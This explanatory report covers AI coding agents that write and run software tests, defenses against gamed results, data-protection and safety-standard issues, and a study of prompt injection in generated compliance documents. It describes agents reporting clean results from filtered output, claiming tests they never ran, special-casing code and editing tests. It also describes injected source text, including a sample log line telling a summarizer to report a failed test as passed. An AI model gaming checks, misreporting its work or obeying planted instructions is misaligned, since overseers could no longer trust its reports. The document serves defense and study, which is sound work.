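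In one case, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". After seeing that the tool had checked 236 files, the agent reported that everything was clean. The tool can print that line even when it finds problems, and a later run found a formatting error. In another case, a plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds with a mock in place of the real service. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

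A model can also report on tests that never took place. Anthropic lists two cases among the shortcomings of Claude Mythos 5. The model once said it had tested its work end to end when it had not, and once concluded, from a test it hadn't run, that it had found a security issue.

Newer models seem to do this less. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the rate of dishonest code summaries in Anthropic's evaluation as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 agents worked on small repositories that each offered a shortcut. Over 12 runs each, most never took the shortcut and reported the job as done. This doesn't contradict the 37%, because a report can contain a wrong claim even when the agent took no shortcut.

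### What each defense misses

| Defense | Edited or skipped test | Code that recognizes the test | Run ended early | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can't edit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden tests | Yes | Usually | Only if every test must report a result | Yes |
| Rerun from a clean copy | Only with protected tests | No | Only if every test must report a result | Yes |
| Signed logs | No | No | Only if someone notices missing results | Yes, if someone compares the log with the report |
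| Comparison of code changes | If the reviewer notices | If the reviewer notices | If the reviewer notices | No |

#### Locked and hidden tests

In ImpossibleBench, restoring the original tests before scoring worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. It didn't stop models from writing special cases to pass the tests. The evaluator also has to restore every other file that affects the run, because an altered configuration file can change the results even when the tests are unchanged.

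Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent see some tests and keep others hidden for the final verdict. In the shop example, one hidden test with a price of 200 would expose the special case for 50.

Hidden tests catch only the faults they check for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library. When the agents could use the tests while working, they passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. The tests also have to stay hidden. Anthropic reports that its models sometimes use answers leaked in a coding environment without telling the user. If an agent can submit many times, the results gradually reveal what the hidden tests contain.

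#### Clean reruns

The shop would start a new machine, fetch the proposed code, add the protected tests and settings, and run everything where the agent has no access. A clean rerun like this would expose invented results and remove the effect of altered caches. The special case for a price of 50 would still pass, because it is part of the code under test.

The tests and the agent's code also usually run in the same process, so the code can interfere with the test results even on a clean machine. The shop should at least require a result from every expected test, which would reveal a run that ended early. It would be safer to send prices to the running program and check its answers in a separate environment that the program can't change.

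#### Signed logs

The framework by Bajaj and Khetan keeps execution logs that nobody can alter afterward. A signature can also show which machine wrote a log, as long as the agent can't use the signing key. Neither safeguard shows that the test was any good, since the special-cased discount function produces a genuine log with two passes.

Logs are most useful for catching false reports, and software can compare the two. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and checks each against the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when it was just asked to look for unfaithful claims. A detector like this would help the shop catch an agent that reported tests it never ran, but not one that ran them on manipulated code and reported the result accurately.

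#### Comparing code changes

A reviewer can check the proposed change for suspicious conditions and edited tests, though edited tests are a poor warning sign because coding agents modify tests more often than others do, as Hora and Robbes found. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents edited test files in 445 of 504 work steps, as expected for tasks that asked for new tests. A narrower search found no added skip markers and no cases where the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. These kinds of cheating may therefore be rare when a task has an honest solution.

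Language models can also act as reviewers. The Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% in larger projects, where a plausible explanation sometimes persuaded them. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably catch more. *SpecBench* cites a study in which model reviewers detected cheating better than hidden tests did, so it makes sense to use both.

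#### Letting the agent fail honestly

The easiest defense is to give the agent an acceptable way to report a problem. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests in real projects fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Stricter instructions also helped, cutting GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems but only from 66% to 54% in real projects.

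The shop could tell agents in its instructions that a clearly explained failing test counts as finished work. It should not tell them that code passing the visible tests is accepted, because that sentence caused a lot of cheating in Vaid's experiments. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that other agents don't see a successful cheat as an approved example.

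## Which laws and standards can generated tests breach?

A generated test can be correct, run in a strict sandbox, report its result accurately and still breach a law, a standard or a contract. The breach can come from the data the test uses, the process around it or the evidence it leaves.

| Problem | Case in the shop | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden data | The agent copies a real customer's record into a test file | Removing the record from every place it has reached |
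| Broken process | The agent writes a change, tests it and publishes it without any human review | Doing the review, and blocking unreviewed releases |
| Unusable evidence | A report for a security assessor lists 40 passed tests but not the version of the shop they ran on | Running the tests again and recording the version |

### A customer record in a test file

Suppose a customer complains about a wrong discount, and the agent looks up the customer in the live database to reproduce the problem. It then writes this test:

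```python
def test_complaint(database):
    add_customer(database, "Anna Kovács", email="anna@example.com",
                 card="4111111111111111", percent=20)
    assert checkout_price(database, "Anna Kovács", 50) == 40
```

The details here are invented, but the agent would have copied real ones, even though the test needed only the 20 percent. The record was in the model's input before the file existed, so if the model is hosted, the record has already been on another company's servers. The file then enters the project's history, where the record remains even after somebody deletes it from the current version. If the test fails, pytest prints the test's code, including the card number, in the CI log.

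Under Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a company must collect personal data for a specific purpose and not use them in a way incompatible with it. It must limit the data to what the purpose requires, keep them secure, and keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It must also be able to show that it does all this. Article 6 requires a legal basis for every use, such as consent or a contract with the customer. The shop's clearest breach is using a name, email address and card number it doesn't need. Sending them to the model's provider may be another breach if the shop has no suitable contract with it.

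Card numbers also fall under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, an industry standard that shops accept through their contracts with banks and payment companies. Requirement 6.5.5 of version 4.0.1 bans live card numbers from development and test environments, unless those environments are part of the protected zone for card data and meet all the standard's requirements. Using an expired card doesn't solve the problem, because banks often reissue the same number with a new date. Assessors check this rule by examining the test data, so they could find the number in the shop's test file.

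ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security, has one control on test information and another on separating development, test and production environments. The detailed advice is in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints unchanged as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). The companion standard advises against copying sensitive information into test environments. A company that does so anyway should authorize each copy separately, log it, remove or mask the sensitive parts, and delete the copy as soon as the test is over. An agent that can query the live database at any time skips the authorization, and probably the other steps too.

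### The test database that Digi forgot

Using real customer data for testing isn't always illegal, though. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such a case in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). In April 2018, after a server failure, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, an ethical hacker got access to data on about 322,000 people and proved it by sending Digi a line from the test database. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

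The CJEU saw a specific link between correcting errors in the subscriber database and providing the service that customers had paid for, so making the copy could be compatible with the original purpose. That link did not justify keeping the copy after the repair. Digi explained that it had overlooked the copy, but the court considered that irrelevant.

A Budapest court then annulled the finding that Digi had misused the data for a new purpose but upheld the finding that it had kept the data too long, as Halász recounts in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The authority cut the fine to 80 million forints. It also took into account that Digi had left open a vulnerability that had been known for nine years and that the data lacked adequate encryption.

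The shop could use the first half of this ruling to argue that it needed Anna Kovács's record to correct her price. The second half is harder to satisfy, because a test database can be temporary but a team writes a regression test to keep it, often for years. The record would still be in the repository long after the shop had settled the complaint.

### When the process breaks a rule

An agent that can edit the shop's code and also holds its publishing token can release a change on its own. PCI DSS requires companies to separate development roles from production roles so that they deploy only reviewed and approved changes. ISO/IEC 27002 similarly advises that no single person should be able to change both environments without prior review, and tests written and passed by the same agent are not a review. Both rules were written with people in mind, but an agent usually works under a developer's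 account, and an assessor would have little reason to treat its changes more leniently.

#### Tool qualification in aircraft and cars

Makers of aircraft and cars face stricter rules because they may have to show that the testing tool itself can be trusted. In aviation, a tool needs qualification, which DO-330 describes, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The level of effort depends on what the tool could get wrong and how critical the software is. The table shows the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

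| What the tool does | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | A code generator | 1 (strictest) |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies dropping another step | A test tool that lets the team skip a separate analysis | 4 |
| Checks the software and could miss an error | A program that compares test results with expected values | 5 |

A test generator would normally be at level 4 or 5. Even level 5 requires the team to define what the tool must do and show that the version they use does it. This is difficult with a hosted model, because it can give different answers to the same request and its provider may update it at any time. It's easier to have qualified people or tools check every generated test, because then the generator needs no qualification. However, the checking takes up some of the time that the generator saved.

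DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires tests to be derived from the requirements. Under that rule, the requirements would determine whether the shop's test should expect 30 or 40. A test that copies its expected value from the code doesn't satisfy the standard, even if the value is right.

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, a software tool is assigned one of three levels. The level depends on whether a malfunction could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one, and on how likely the team is to prevent or notice the malfunction. A generator of tests for brake software clearly could miss an error. It gets the lowest level, which requires no qualification, if later checks would almost certainly reveal its mistakes. If the team relies on the generated tests alone, the generator gets the highest level, and the team needs evidence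 such as a validation of the tool.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to test and review their products' security regularly and effectively, and to include test reports in the technical documentation. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027. The Act would not cover the shop's website alone, but it would probably cover an app that customers download.

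The Act doesn't prohibit generated tests, but they may not meet its requirement to test "effectively". A hundred generated tests would fill a report, but the manufacturer would learn little about security if none of them tried a discount over 100 percent or a stolen login.

### When is a test generator high-risk under the AI Act?

An ordinary test generator falls outside the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas says this is the purpose the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

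A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover this route. The second is to serve a use listed in Annex III, which doesn't include software testing. The law firm William Fry summarizes the listed uses as falling within biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

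Borderline cases depend on what else the tool does. If the provider also sold a test generator as a way to rank testers by performance, it would be an employment system and very likely high-risk. An AI self-test inside a medical device, which decides whether the device is safe to switch on, could be a safety component. A generator that a device maker uses only in its own office is harder to classify that way, because it never becomes part of the device. Its bad tests could let a dangerous fault through, but a compiler or a spreadsheet carries the same risk.

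The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. They can also still be clarified before the high-risk duties apply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that this year's amendment postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Generated tests can affect compliance with the Act even if the generator isn't high-risk. A company that sells an AI system for screening job applicants has to test that system, and its technical documentation must include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. This requirement still applies if an agent wrote the tests and the report.

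### Attacks on generated compliance documents

False evidence can come from a dishonest agent that invents test results, or from an outsider who plants a false value in the material a model uses to write the report. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) measured how often such planting works for industrial documents, such as chemical hazard summaries, customs classifications and quality-control reports.

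They chose six such tasks and invented five source documents for each. Five models turned the sources into structured documents. Each attack either hid an instruction in the source document or added one at the end of the prompt. The instruction was to replace a true value, leave something out, change the format, reveal confidential information, or ignore part of the original instructions. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded.

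This average reflects the choice of models more than the danger to a particular company. Three of the five were small open models from 2024 or earlier, with rates of 89.7% (Qwen2.5-7B), 85.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 83.8% (Mistral 7B). The other two, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, had rates of 55.8% and 10.7%, and the next table breaks down their results.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
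|---|---|---|
| Replace a true value with a false one | 100% | 45% |
| Leave information out | About 63% | 5% |
| Change the format | 46% | 1% |
| Reveal confidential information | 40% | 2% |
| Ignore the original instructions | 30% | 0% |

The 63% is calculated from GPT-4o's average and its other rates. The top row is the most worrying for test reports. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like ordinary work, since users often ask a model to correct a wrong number. A line in the shop's test log could say that test 14 had failed because of a network fault and should appear as passed, and an agent summarizing the log might well treat that as true.

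The exact rates may be somewhat unreliable. Watson and colleagues counted successes by searching the output for known text, which might also count warnings that quote the attacker's text. In one case, Claude kept the real price of $11,040 and noted that somebody had tried to change it to one cent. In another, it warned about a confidential reference number but repeated the number, which was an actual leak. The paper also calls the Claude model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in one place and "Claude Sonnet 5" in another. The design it describes, with three wordings of each instruction, would give 4,500 attacks rather than 3,000.

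Instructions hidden in a source document worked less often (57.0%) than those added to the prompt (73.2%). The lower figure is more relevant to an outsider who can send a document but can't change the prompt. None of the tasks involved software tests. The closest were probably quality-control reports, where 70.4% of attacks succeeded.

Watson and colleagues recommend checking values against several sources. This is easier for software tests than for a chemical's hazard sheet. The test runner can produce a machine-readable list of results, and an ordinary program can copy the numbers into the report. The model then writes only the explanation, so a planted sentence can't change a fail to a pass in the table.

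### Can a classifier score GDPR compliance?

Bajaj and Khetan report a "GDPR Compliance Accuracy" of 91.8% for their framework, along with 94.7% for ISO/IEC 27001 and 93.1% for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Calculating accuracy requires a correct answer for each test artifact, but they don't explain who decided whether an artifact complied with the GDPR, or how. Their data consist of Java bugs and software metrics, for which GDPR compliance would rarely be in question.

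The Digi case shows why such an answer can't come from the file alone. Digi's copy complied with the GDPR while the company needed it for the repair, but breached the regulation months later. A program that looked only at the database would have given it the same score on both dates, because it would have lacked information about why Digi had made the copy and whether the repair was finished. The Hungarian authority and the Budapest court had this information and still disagreed about one of the two violations.

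The same goes for the shop's test. The file is harmless if Anna Kovács is a made-up customer. If she is real, whether the test is lawful depends on the purpose, the legal basis, the contract with the model's provider, and how long the shop keeps the file, none of which appears in the test code.

The scores for ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's framework also have problems. Organizations, not test files, conform to ISO/IEC 27001, and they can't leave out any of the requirements in the standard's main clauses (ISO/IEC, 2022). A test file can at most be evidence that one control isn't working. NIST's framework is voluntary, so a test can't violate it in the legal sense unless the company has promised a customer to follow it. The council behind PCI DSS similarly says in *Can PCI DSS compliance be determined by testing only pre-production environments* that an assessor can't confirm compliance until the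 real system is in use.

The base-rate problem applies here too: if only 5% of the artifacts broke the rules, a program that approved everything would score 95%.

A scanner can still flag text that looks like an email address, a card number or a national identity number, so that a person can find out where it came from. Software can support a warning such as "Possible personal data in line 2", but not a score such as "91.8% compliant". The scanner would have flagged the shop's test, and somebody could have replaced the record before it entered the project's history. It should also run before the text goes to the model, because by the time there is a file to scan, the provider already has the data.

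### What helps?

In interviews by Santana and colleagues, 7 of the 15 testers mentioned privacy and security, and one called information leaks the main concern in the workplace. Some remove sensitive details before writing a prompt, and others run models on restricted servers. The true level of concern may be higher, because many invited testers declined to take part, citing confidentiality agreements or company limits on language models. Testers can check text before pasting it into a chat window, but nobody has that chance when an agent fetches its own data.

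**Synthetic data** is the best default. The shop's test works just as well with "Test Customer" and a test card number from the payment service, and no real customer data can leak. However, invented customers tend to lack the irregularities that often cause bugs, such as an apostrophe in a name, a second account or a discount from 2019. The team can copy these features without copying the person's record. Data from a model trained on real customer records need more care, because the model may reproduce some of those records. A forgotten test customer with a 100 percent discount could also let someone order for free. PCI DSS bans test data and test accounts from live systems, so the team has to remove them before release.

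**Masking** replaces the sensitive parts of real records. It keeps more of the oddities, so it suits large tests of a whole system, for which ISO/IEC 27002 acknowledges that teams may need realistic data in bulk. Replacing names is often not enough, because a postcode, a birth date and an unusual order can still identify somebody. If the shop can trace the masked record back to the customer, the GDPR still applies. The masking should also happen before the agent gets access, because asking the agent to mask the data means giving it the originals.

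Audit records help prove what happened. For each test run, the shop could record the version of the code, the tests, the model, the source of the data and the raw result. These records would have made the report of 40 passed tests traceable. They wouldn't make an unlawful copy lawful, and they can create a new violation. Bajaj and Khetan want logs that nobody can alter, but if such a log contains Anna Kovács's record, the shop can't delete the record when the GDPR requires it to. The log should therefore contain a reference to the data instead of the data itself.

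Finally, the shop needs a named person who answers for these decisions. The agent can't, and under the GDPR the company remains responsible whatever tool it uses. Experience with permission prompts suggests that a signature means little if the person signs fifty reports a day. It seems better to reserve it for the few decisions that depend on context, such as whether a test may use live data, for what purpose, and on what date somebody will delete the copy. Digi apparently had nobody responsible for deciding when to delete its copy.
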